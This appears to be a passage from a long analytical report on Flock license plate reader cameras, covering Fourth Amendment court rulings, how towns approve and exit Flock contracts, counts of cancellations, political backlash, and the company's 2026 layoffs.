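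Skeptics argue that if an officer may lawfully note one passing car, it is also lawful to combine a hundred such notes. The usual reply is that expectations of privacy have always depended partly on how much work surveillance takes. Tailing a car around the clock for a month takes a team of officers, so police did it only to serious suspects. Records that are easy to search remove that limit. This reply is convincing for a record that really covers a month of travel, but less so for a handful of sightings.

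Officers also can't easily know in advance when they need a warrant. An officer who types in a plate number doesn't know whether the system will return no scans or 500. If the number of results decides whether he has carried out a Fourth Amendment search, he learns that he needed a warrant only after he has looked. Courts could avoid this by requiring a warrant for every search of certain databases, whatever the search returns, but they would still have to decide which databases hold enough scans to require one.

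### Norfolk's 176 cameras

Courts have ruled both ways on Flock cameras in Norfolk, Virginia. In 2024 a state judge there threw out Flock evidence in a robbery case, *Commonwealth v. Bell*, because police had obtained it without a warrant. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment*, updated in August 2026, calls *Bell* the only ruling of its kind, though a federal judge in Oklahoma has since issued another. *Bell* has had little influence in Virginia. In October 2025 the state's Court of Appeals ruled in *Commonwealth v. Church* that Norfolk's cameras were not as intrusive as the cell towers in *Carpenter* or the planes over Baltimore, even when the city kept scans for 30 days.

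Two residents, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued the city in federal court in 2024 with lawyers from the Institute for Justice. They argued that the city's 176 cameras recorded them so often, and the city kept the scans so long, that police could reconstruct their lives, though they didn't object to any single photograph. Judge Mark Davis let the case go ahead in February 2025 because their allegations could have amounted to a constitutional violation. After seeing the evidence, he ruled for the city on January 27, 2026.

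That evidence shows in unusual detail how often police cameras record particular drivers. Norfolk, a city of 66 square miles, has 75 clusters of cameras, many at busy intersections. Over four and a half months in early 2025, they photographed Schmidt's vehicles about 475 times and Arrington's about 325 times. On average they captured a full plate number two or three times a day. When they did so more than once in a day, the scans were typically 2.5 to 3.5 miles and 45 to 50 minutes apart. Both drivers' main cars were among the 5 percent of vehicles with the most full plate matches.

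Davis compared two or three scans a day with the 101 locations a day in *Carpenter*, and with planes that recorded every car in view. He wrote that Norfolk's system had "many thousands more blind spots than it has unblinking eyes". It couldn't consistently show where trips started and ended, or where a driver stopped on the way. He accepted that a well-placed camera might reveal that someone attends a particular church, but said a lawful police camera outside the church would too.

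The plaintiffs answered that police can fill the gaps with other evidence, such as doorbell video. Davis rejected this as a "jigsaw" theory, reasoning that the more other work police have to do, the less the cameras themselves are tracking anyone. That is a fair reading of the Baltimore ruling, in which the planes recorded whole journeys and police needed outside evidence mainly to identify the people, who appeared as dots. Plate scans, by contrast, miss most of a journey but include a plate number that police can trace directly to the registered owner.

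Davis also ruled that the plaintiffs could challenge the recording and storage of their scans but not the searches, because Norfolk's police had never searched for either plaintiff's plate outside the litigation. Drivers who can prove that police searched for their plates are mostly criminal defendants, though released audit logs now let some others find out.

Schmidt and Arrington appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the court that decided the Baltimore case. Their lawyers, Soyfer and Frommer (2026), set out their case on April 13 in *Opening Brief of Appellants*. A week later, EFF and the ACLU, joined by the ACLU of Virginia, asked the court to reverse Davis's ruling in *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). According to the ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk*, the brief describes how plate readers collect sensitive location data, including from people not suspected of any crime, and combine it in "sprawling,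 interconnected databases" with inconsistent retention periods.

As the word "interconnected" suggests, the weakest part of Davis's count is that it covers only the city's own cameras. It apparently leaves out 43 Flock cameras in Norfolk whose owners share scans with the police, and every camera outside the city. Virginia law keeps Norfolk's scans within the state, but someone who lives in Norfolk and works in another Virginia city could appear in both cities' records.

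The Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* also supports the plaintiffs, even though the group has written a model law that would let police keep plate readers. The federal government sided with Norfolk in the district court. By early December 2026, nobody had reported a ruling from the Fourth Circuit.

### What the Supreme Court's geofence case changes

While the Norfolk appeal was pending, the Supreme Court reversed the Fourth Circuit in another location case. Police in Virginia, looking for a man who had robbed a credit union in 2019, got a geofence warrant, which ordered Google to hand over data about every phone within 150 meters of the building around the time of the robbery. Google's Location History recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters. A panel of the Fourth Circuit ruled that two hours of this data was too little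 to involve a Fourth Amendment search.

On June 29, 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected the idea that the Fourth Amendment applies only after police have intruded too much, according to the official summary of *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). The Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

*Chatrie* weakens a common defense of plate readers, that a particular search returned only a few scans. If the Fourth Amendment protects a kind of record, it protects two hours of those records as well as two months. The ruling also suggests an answer to the practical problem with the mosaic theory, because an officer knows what kind of database he is searching before he sees any results.

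But *Chatrie* was about phones, which go with their owners into homes and doctors' offices. Location History recorded an average of 720 positions a day. The Court stressed that police had picked a short period out of "an all-encompassing database", and that people use Location History as a personal journal. Nobody uses Flock's scans that way. A judge could accept this reasoning and still find, as Davis did, that two or three scans a day from fixed points are not an all-encompassing record. *Chatrie* therefore makes the number of scans police retrieve less important, but leaves open how much a camera network has to record before the Fourth Amendment applies.

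### Two rulings a day apart

The first major win against Flock after *Chatrie* came from Oklahoma. A Tulsa County sheriff's deputy, Freddie Alaniz, searched Flock for a car whose only suspicious feature was its California plates. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) reports that he typed "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons, though he had seen no violation and collected no evidence of a crime. The system returned a month of the car's locations, with more than 50 sightings across several states.

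On October 1, 2026, in *United States v. Kyle*, Judge Sara Hill ruled that searching Flock's records was a search under the Fourth Amendment, and she threw out the evidence obtained without a warrant. She called the system "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance" (Reason, *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights*, 2026). In her view, courts may need to reconsider how they apply older precedents as surveillance technology advances (Rowe, *Judge rules Flock cameras violate the Fourth Amendment*, 2026). Flock expects a higher court to overturn the ruling (Constantin, *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional*, 2026).

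Alaniz's search was very hard to defend. His motive doesn't determine whether it was a search under the Fourth Amendment, since the same scans would reveal as much about a murder suspect. But it does affect how much a warrant rule would have changed, because Alaniz could not have gotten a warrant, while detectives with evidence against a murder suspect probably could have.

The next day a California judge dismissed the suit that EFF and the ACLU of Northern California had brought against San Jose. They had relied on the state constitution, which bans unreasonable searches and guarantees privacy. When they sued in November 2025, the city had nearly 500 cameras and kept scans for a year, according to EFF. In March 2026 the city council cut the storage period to 30 days and banned cameras near abortion clinics and places of worship, according to CAIR, a Muslim civil rights group whose California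 branch is one of the plaintiffs.

Menconi (2026) reports in *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case* that Judge Jeffrey El-Hajj followed a California appeals court that had found no reasonable expectation of privacy on public streets. The title of EFF's *Order After Hearing* (2026) indicates that he was ruling on a demurrer, a request to dismiss a case because the plaintiffs would lose even if everything they alleged were true. He therefore didn't need to know how much San Jose's cameras record. This makes his ruling harsher on opponents of the cameras than that of Davis, who left room for a different result with more cameras.

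Nishar and Crocker (2026), in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*, called the dismissal "extremely disappointing". The groups are appealing, according to Cedar News' *Civil liberties groups appeal San Jose ALPR court loss* (2026). The Institute for Justice's *Three San Jose Residents File Federal Class Action Lawsuit* (2026) announced a second case in April. The ruling doesn't decide that case, because the second case relies on the Fourth Amendment.

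Most judges have sided with the police. In a leading example, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion* in *United States v. Martin* (2024) reasons that fixed cameras capture "images of locations, not individuals", as quoted by Davis. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio's *Opinion and Order* in *United States v. Sturdivant* (2025) calls the question "close and difficult", but the judge still let prosecutors use the evidence.

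The law professor Tokson (2026) wrote on November 10, in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, that recent federal and state cases indicate that the cameras are unconstitutional. Most rulings have gone the other way, and another did later that month. Judge Bill Lewis of Alabama rejected Hill's reasoning in the case of a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex, according to *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026). Lewis cited the rule from *Knotts*, described a scan as "a snapshot of the suspect's location at a discrete time", and declined to speculate about what Flock's cameras might do in the future.

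None of these trial judges has to follow the others' rulings. A decision from the Fourth Circuit would bind federal trial judges in five states. If two appeals courts disagreed, the Supreme Court would be more likely to hear the question.

### How often the cameras record a typical car

Davis's reasoning depends on how often cameras record a driver, so it matters whether Norfolk is typical. Flock's 120,000 cameras make about 20 billion scans a month, and the United States has roughly 290 million registered vehicles. That is an average of 69 scans a month per vehicle, or 2.3 a day, which is in the range Davis found too low and less than a fortieth of the rate in *Carpenter*.

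Few cars are close to that average. If a tenth of all vehicles accounted for half the scans, because their drivers make deliveries or commute through suburbs with many cameras, each of those vehicles would appear about 345 times a month, or more than 11 times a day. The rest would average 38 times a month, and those in places without cameras might not appear at all. Even 11 scans a day is about a ninth of the rate in *Carpenter*, but each scan is more precise. The records in that case placed a phone within an area of an eighth of a square mile to four square miles, while a scan places a car at a particular camera.

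Camera density also varies widely. Flock averages about one camera for every 30 square miles of land nationwide, while Norfolk has 2.7 per square mile. San Jose, with 474 cameras in about 180 square miles, has almost the same density as Norfolk, so a court that found Norfolk's cameras too sparse to matter would have little reason to treat San Jose's differently based on density alone.

Courts that want to measure how much a network reveals about a driver should count the places where cameras scanned her car as well as the scans, because the number of scans alone can be misleading. A commuter who passes one highway camera twice a day has about 40 scans in a working month, all at the same spot. The same number of scans spread over 20 different places would reveal much more about her life.

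The Norfolk evidence is another reason to distrust the national average. Schmidt and Arrington drove some of the most frequently recorded cars in a city with many cameras, yet their rate was about the same as the national average. The two figures probably measure different things. The Norfolk rate covers only full plate matches on the city's own cameras in early 2025, while Flock's total covers all its customers more than a year later and may include partial reads and duplicates. The Norfolk ranking may also include every visitor who drove through once, which would make it easier for a resident to reach the top 5 percent.

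### What courts have treated as decisive

No court has said how many cameras a city can have, or how many scans police can look up, before they need a warrant. Davis wrote that it is "impossible to identify a static demarcation point". Police won many earlier cases in which they had only a few scans. A passage from *Sturdivant* in the legal blog post *N.D.Ohio* lists one case with two images, another with three locations and a third with about two dozen snapshots over ten weeks. But police also won *United States v. Bowers* (2021), in which they had 106 results from 33 locations.

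| Case | What police had or could look up | Rate | Fourth Amendment search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter* (2018) | 127 days of phone locations | 101 a day | Yes |
| Baltimore planes (2021) | 45 days of aerial images | Nearly continuous in daylight | Yes |
| *Chatrie* (2026) | Two hours of phone locations | One every two minutes | Yes |
| *Bowers* (2021) | Four and a half months of scans | Less than one a day | No |
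| *Schmidt* (2026) | 21 days of scans from one city | Two or three a day | No |
| *Kyle* (2026) | A month of scans from several states | About two a day | Yes |

Davis and Hill reached opposite conclusions about plate readers because Davis asked whether one city's cameras could record nearly all of a person's movements, while Hill looked at what an officer could learn from a network that covers several states and is still growing. The scan rate doesn't explain the difference. At two or three scans a day, Norfolk's database would have held about 40 to 60 scans of each plaintiff at any time, roughly as many as Alaniz got from one search. If appeals courts adopt Hill's approach, sharing through National Lookup will count against the police even in a town with only a few cameras.

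In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court held that accessing seven days of phone location records was a Fourth Amendment search, but left open whether accessing a shorter period would be. After *Chatrie*, two hours is enough for phones. If courts treat license plate scans the same way, police can no longer safely defend a search by arguing that it covered only a short period.

The density of cameras still matters to judges who follow Davis. He wrote that the result might be different if a city had a camera at one street corner, "and the next, and the next". Norfolk has about 1,700 miles of road and one cluster of cameras for every 23 miles. But the cameras stand where traffic is heaviest, so the share of trips they record is much larger than the share of roads they cover. His approach also gives police a legal reason to delete scans early. At the national average rate, a database would hold about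 16 scans of each car if police kept them for seven days and 69 if they kept them for 30.

Hotlist alerts would probably remain legal after a ruling against the police, because judges agree that a camera may read a plate in public view. Police with a plate number and evidence against the driver could usually get a warrant to search stored scans, and they wouldn't need one in an emergency. A warrant to search by description would be harder to get. The Brown University investigators were looking for a gray Nissan with Florida plates, and a warrant for every such car near the campus would have covered innocent drivers too. A geofence warrant has the same problem, and the Supreme Court left it to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the one in *Chatrie* was specific enough.

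## Whether towns control the cameras they rent

Unless the courts step in, most decisions about plate readers belong to state and local governments, and Flock says communities should make them. That position is convincing only if elected officials approved the cameras, knew what they were approving, and can get rid of the cameras if they change their minds.

### Who approves the cameras

In many towns, the council votes on Flock purchases in public. The City of Troy, Michigan, listed its purchase as "Standard Purchasing Resolution 4", at about $74,000 for the first year. The resolution waived competitive bidding and used a cooperative contract, which lets a government buy on terms that a purchasing group has already negotiated. Skipping the bidding saves time, but it leaves a council with no other vendor's privacy terms to compare.

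Knox County, Tennessee, had about 140 Flock cameras by August 2026, and its sheriff's office wanted to add 270 more with state grant money. WIVK's *Knox Commissioners Question Flock Camera Purchases Made Below Review Threshold* (2026) reports that Commissioner Larsen Jay found multiple payments to Flock of $24,990 in the records, $10 less than the amount that would have triggered a review by the mayor's office. He also found pairs of $12,500 payments. $24,990 would rent five cameras for a year at the roughly $5,000 per camera that Washington, DC, paid.

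Jay called the pattern a red flag, whether or not anyone had intended it. A representative of the sheriff's office told him, "I can see your point completely, sir". The representative was acknowledging how the payments look, not that anyone had split them to avoid review. Flock says government agencies should follow their own purchasing rules. That answer is legally reasonable, but Flock received the payments and could have noticed the pattern too.

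The county commission then voted unanimously to switch off the cameras and take them down within 30 days, WPLN reports. The ordinance also requires that the data be deleted, except for criminal investigations, and bans new agreements with plate reader companies. It didn't void the existing contract, so the county may still owe Flock money, according to farragutpress' *ALPR cameras being taken down after unanimous vote* (2026). The sheriff's office had reportedly just spent $800,000 on Flock cameras. Jay said he didn't mind paying to start over.

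In neighboring Anderson County, an operations captain in the sheriff's office signed a 24-month renewal in December 2023. The county's law director considers it invalid because the commission never approved it. Commissioners voted 9–6 in October 2026 to leave the county's two working cameras on anyway (Pounds, 2026, *Commission rejects pause*). They also arranged to hear whether Flock could sue if they didn't ratify the contract. Even a valid renewal would have expired in December 2025 if it ran from the day the captain signed it.

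Officials elsewhere have also bypassed their councils. Police in Maryville, Tennessee, began using Flock in 2020, four years before the city council voted on it. When Denver's council voted to end the city's relationship with Flock, the mayor negotiated a free six-month extension that needed no approval. The ACLU has sued Huntington, West Virginia, alleging that the city signed with Flock without following its own procedures. In November 2026, Milwaukee's council voted unanimously to require its approval for any plate reader contract.

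These cases come from places where somebody checked, so they don't show how often councils get bypassed. They do show that a single sheriff's captain can make the decision Flock attributes to the "community." A state could fix this cheaply by requiring a public vote on every plate reader agreement, including renewals and free trials.

### What a town signs

Flock owns the cameras it rents to towns. Under its contract with the City of Everett, Washington, the company supplies the cameras, online platform, poles and installation labor, and solar panels where needed. The city therefore normally depends on Flock to take the equipment down.

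A town can own its data without fully controlling it. The City of Everett's contract requires both parties to comply with the law, "including responding to any subpoena request(s)". Someone with a valid subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, may therefore be able to get the city's scans from Flock without going to the city. Flock's default terms also give the company the broad license that the ACLU criticizes.

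Stanley warned in April 2026 about Flock changing those terms. Whether a change affects an existing customer depends on the wording of its contract. A town is safer if it attaches the full terms to the signed agreement than if it accepts whatever version Flock publishes online. Langley has promised a plain-English explanation of the contract. It would help councils most if it covered changes to the terms, the cost of leaving early and the deadline for removing cameras.

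Ending a contract can be cheap. Before Hays County, Texas, voted to end its contract in October 2025, a speaker told commissioners that doing so would cost $3,000, according to Community Impact's *Hays County terminates automatic license plate reader contract* (2025). Knox County could face a much larger bill.

A council's vote also covers only its own cameras. Stores and homeowners associations can keep theirs, and another government may control the roads. The UC Now's *White County reverses course on AI surveillance cameras* (2026) reports that after White County, Tennessee, turned against the cameras, a resident asked who at the state level could order them off state roads.

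### The false answer in Oshkosh

In April 2026 the city council of Oshkosh, Wisconsin, met to vote on a Flock contract. One member asked whether the system created heat maps that could reveal where a vehicle had driven over time. According to Marlow and Stanley, Flock's chief information security officer answered that it did not "create a pattern or heat map of an individual's movement", and the council approved the contract.

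The next morning the city learned that the answer was wrong. The council met again that day and revoked its approval. "I don't know how this body can govern if someone tells untruths," said the deputy mayor, Joe Stephenson.

Flock later admitted that its system produces a heat map, which shows where cameras have photographed a vehicle over as much as a month. It called the false answer "one small misconception" and the dispute "a minor nuance", and complained that the council hadn't given it a chance to explain.

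Flock's explanation rests on a real distinction, because the map shows separate sightings and not the route between them. But the council member had asked whether a map could reveal where a car had been, and a month of sightings does that. The security officer may have misunderstood the question or not known about the feature. Either way, the council had to rely on him. Before voting, it could have asked Flock to look up a volunteer's car and show everything an officer would see.

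Sheboygan, Wisconsin, moved to end its contract later in 2026, after its police decided they couldn't trust Flock. A Flock sales representative had offered to sell the city's engineering department five years of traffic data. If the data came from Sheboygan's own cameras, Flock was trying to sell the city information derived from scans the city supposedly owned, although traffic counts needn't identify any driver.

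### Cameras that stayed up or came back

Verona, Wisconsin, voted in November 2025 not to renew its contracts with Flock and repeatedly asked the company to take its cameras down. Flock sent a sales team to propose a new contract. When the city asked about removing the cameras itself, Flock objected, so the city covered them with trash bags. The company removed them on February 4, 2026. Flock said that it could switch cameras off remotely and that Verona's had not been operating, though residents can't tell by looking at a camera whether it is off. It also said that canceling mid-contract follows a separate process from its standard one, and Verona's contracts did run until April and July.

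Cleveland police kept using the cameras after the contract expired in June 2026, while the city reconsidered. The city later passed a six-month extension.

The more serious complaints are that Flock acted against a town's instructions. Officials in Littleton, Massachusetts, say the company switched five cameras back on without telling them. In Plymouth, Minnesota, the police chief had his staff unplug the cameras after Flock didn't respond to the city's cancellation notice, according to Slashdot's *Flock Reinstalled Its Cameras After Another City Canceled Its Contract* (2026), which quotes The Drive.

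Flock also put cameras back up in Grass Valley, California, less than a month after police removed them all. It did the same that September in Dayton, Minnesota, as TechSpot's *Flock can't seem to take no for an answer* (2026) reports. Dayton had told Flock that the program was on hold and not to carry out any work orders. Residents complained after spotting two cameras, according to Tom's Hardware's *Flock ignores Minnesota city’s orders not to reinstall AI surveillance cameras*.

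Flock was more likely careless than defiant, because it earns nothing from two cameras in a city that has stopped paying. It has also made installation mistakes in a city that wanted its equipment. Roanoke, Virginia, had approved 75 Flock gunshot detectors, but found that 30 of the first 41 were in unapproved places, including a homeowner's yard. The reason matters less to residents than the fact that a camera may be recording them after their council voted to stop. A contract could require Flock to certify in writing when each camera stopped recording, and to pay a daily penalty for any camera still standing after a deadline.

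Other towns left Flock with less trouble. In Mountain View, California, the police chief shut down all 30 cameras on February 2, 2026, and the council voted unanimously to end the contract 22 days later. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board says 29 of the 30 had a statewide search setting switched on without the city's knowledge, which allowed about 600,000 unauthorized searches by more than 250 California agencies. The city did not learn of this access for more than a year.

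### How many places have left

No official body counts canceled contracts, and the groups that do are mostly campaigning against the cameras. They also use different counting rules. In OPB's report, DeFlock's total was at least 100 on August 21, including cities that dropped companies similar to Flock. Five days later, it was "more than 90" in Gioino (2026), *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*.

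| Who counted | Period or date | Total | What the total includes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Flock Cameras | August 2021 to May 2026 | 82 contracts in 28 states | Terminated Flock contracts | Common Dreams |
| Marlow of the ACLU | 13 months to July 2026 | Nearly 60 municipalities | Flock contracts canceled or not renewed | Democracy Now! |
| DeFlock | August 21, 2026 | At least 100 cities | Cameras deactivated or contracts canceled, Flock or similar companies | OPB |
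| DeFlock | August 26, 2026 | More than 90 cities | Moves to cancel or reject Flock contracts | Gioino |
| Secure Justice | 2021 to August 2026 | 214 cities and counties | Places that dropped Flock | TechSpot |
| DeFlock | September 23, 2026 | More than 130 cities in 20 states | Ended Flock contracts | De Dora and Villegas Bravo |

The total of 214 comes from Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, and covers an earlier period than DeFlock's 130, so growth over time doesn't explain the difference. Secure Justice includes counties, and DeFlock's list is probably incomplete, since it covers 20 states while Ban Flock Cameras had already found terminations in 28 by May.

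Secure Justice's figures fit well with those from Ban Flock Cameras. Of the 214 places Secure Justice counted as leaving Flock, 90 left in August, four times as many as in July. That implies that 124 left before August, about 22 of them in July. If Ban Flock Cameras was right that 82 had left by May, about 20 left in June, which is plausible. So 214 is probably the best estimate for the end of August, or about 4 percent of Flock's roughly 5,000 police customers.

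The ACLU keeps a list, last updated on November 18, of about 65 places that have dropped Flock, including a few that rejected it before signing. Six entries are from July, 22 from August, five from September and four from October, so departures may have peaked in August. But the list is incomplete. It mentions seven government bodies in one Wisconsin county that left Flock, but only two have their own entries. The Institute for Justice (2026) reports October departures that the ACLU doesn't list, including El Lago, Texas, and Arvada, Colorado. Maries County, Missouri, ended its contract that month after Flock officials failed to show up for a meeting.

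Flock says it is still growing. In August it said it had added seven times as many customers in 2026 as it had lost, and it later said new partnerships with cities outnumbered non-renewals by ten to one. The first ratio could include businesses and homeowners associations. The second is hard to reconcile with Langley's remark to Bloomberg that Flock rarely adds new cities. A ten-to-one ratio would have required 900 new cities for August's departures alone. Flock may be counting only expired contracts as non-renewals, not those that towns ended early, as Arvada and Maries County did. Flock could clear this up by publishing how many police customers it gained and lost each month.

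### Why they leave, and what replaces Flock

The Los Angeles Police Department, the most prominent customer to leave, let its contract expire in 2026, citing privacy, civil liberties and public backlash. But its chief information officer said the department wanted stronger contractual protections and that a new contract was in the works. Flock blamed "misconceptions" and hoped to resume service soon. Los Angeles may therefore end up using the cameras again under a better contract.

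Denver and other cities have replaced Flock with Axon, so a canceled contract doesn't always mean fewer plate readers. Two of the Hays County commissioners who voted to leave Flock wanted to look at other vendors. Tallahassee, Florida, by contrast, suspended its contracts with both Flock and Motorola, and Tempe, Arizona, said it wouldn't look for a replacement. Counting these two groups separately would better measure opposition to plate readers themselves.

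Tempe left Flock even though its monthly audits had found no misuse and its mayor, Corey Woods, said the cameras had helped police. Woods concluded that "the risk of misuse is too great." Three hours later the nearby town of Cave Creek also left, partly because it couldn't guarantee residents' privacy once other agencies had searched its scans. Gioino describes Tempe as reliably Democratic and Cave Creek as leaning Republican. Flock's spokesperson replied that without the cameras, cases would take longer to solve and victims might wait longer for justice.

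Opposition on the right extends beyond one Arizona town. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, complained of "no warrant and no oversight" in its petition *Tell Knox County Commissioners*. It also wrongly claimed that Flock stores the data indefinitely; the company caps retention at a year. A commissioner in Sullivan County, Tennessee, said that Flock's chief executive "should be hanged" for treason, according to Griffin (2026) in *Flock cameras divide Tennessee governments, residents over privacy*. The Republican-controlled state governments of Texas and Florida significantly restricted the use of Flock within two weeks of each other, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*. The bills in Congress to restrict plate readers also come from both parties.

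None of this shows what most residents think. About 100 people packed the meeting in Knox County, which has roughly half a million residents, and people content with the cameras have little reason to attend. Elected officials are divided. Councils in Fort Wayne, Indiana, and Wylie, Texas, voted unanimously not to renew, while those in El Cerrito, California, and North Kingstown, Rhode Island, split 3–2 on whether to leave. Athens County, Ohio, renewed its contract despite an ACLU campaign. A good opinion poll would ask separately about alerts for stolen cars, stored scans and access by outside police, because someone could support the first and oppose the others.

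Vandals have attacked cameras in at least 36 states, and Langley told OPB that people with concerns should go to their city council instead.

### The job cuts

Flock had about 1,600 employees before October 2026, when voluntary departures reduced its staff by 18 percent, according to *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, 2026). Flock then cut 391 jobs on December 2, leaving 1,018 employees. The October percentage implies that somewhat fewer remained, but on either figure Flock lost more than a third of its staff in about two months. That put it close to its size in April 2024, when it had just over 900 employees.

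Primack connects the layoffs to the controversies over police misuse and the cancellations that followed. In an email to the remaining staff, Langley and his cofounder Paige Todd called the past year the most challenging the company had faced and wrote that some of the challenges were "industry-wide" and others "specific to Flock". The company blamed slower-than-expected growth and, as ABC News notes, did not specifically cite officers' misuse of the cameras.

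Lost contracts alone can't explain cuts this large. Tempe's contract was worth $80,000, and El Cerrito's would have cost about $105,000 a year. If all 214 places had paid $100,000 a year, Flock would have lost about $21 million, or 4 percent of its annual recurring revenue. A few large customers, such as Los Angeles, could push that share higher, but probably not close to a third.

The backlash could have hurt Flock more by discouraging new customers and expansion. Knox County's 270 additional cameras would have been worth about $1.35 million a year at Washington's price, several times as much as the Tempe and El Cerrito contracts combined. Burnsville, Minnesota, and two Rhode Island towns turned Flock down before signing anything. A company that hires for rapid growth can end up overstaffed even while its revenue is rising.

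The timing fits this explanation, since the October cuts came soon after the wave of cancellations in August. But Flock also sells drones, video cameras and software, and it hasn't said which products fell short of its forecasts. If orders for plate readers dropped after August while its other products kept selling, the backlash was probably the main cause. If sales of all its products slowed before the summer, Flock had most likely just expanded too fast.
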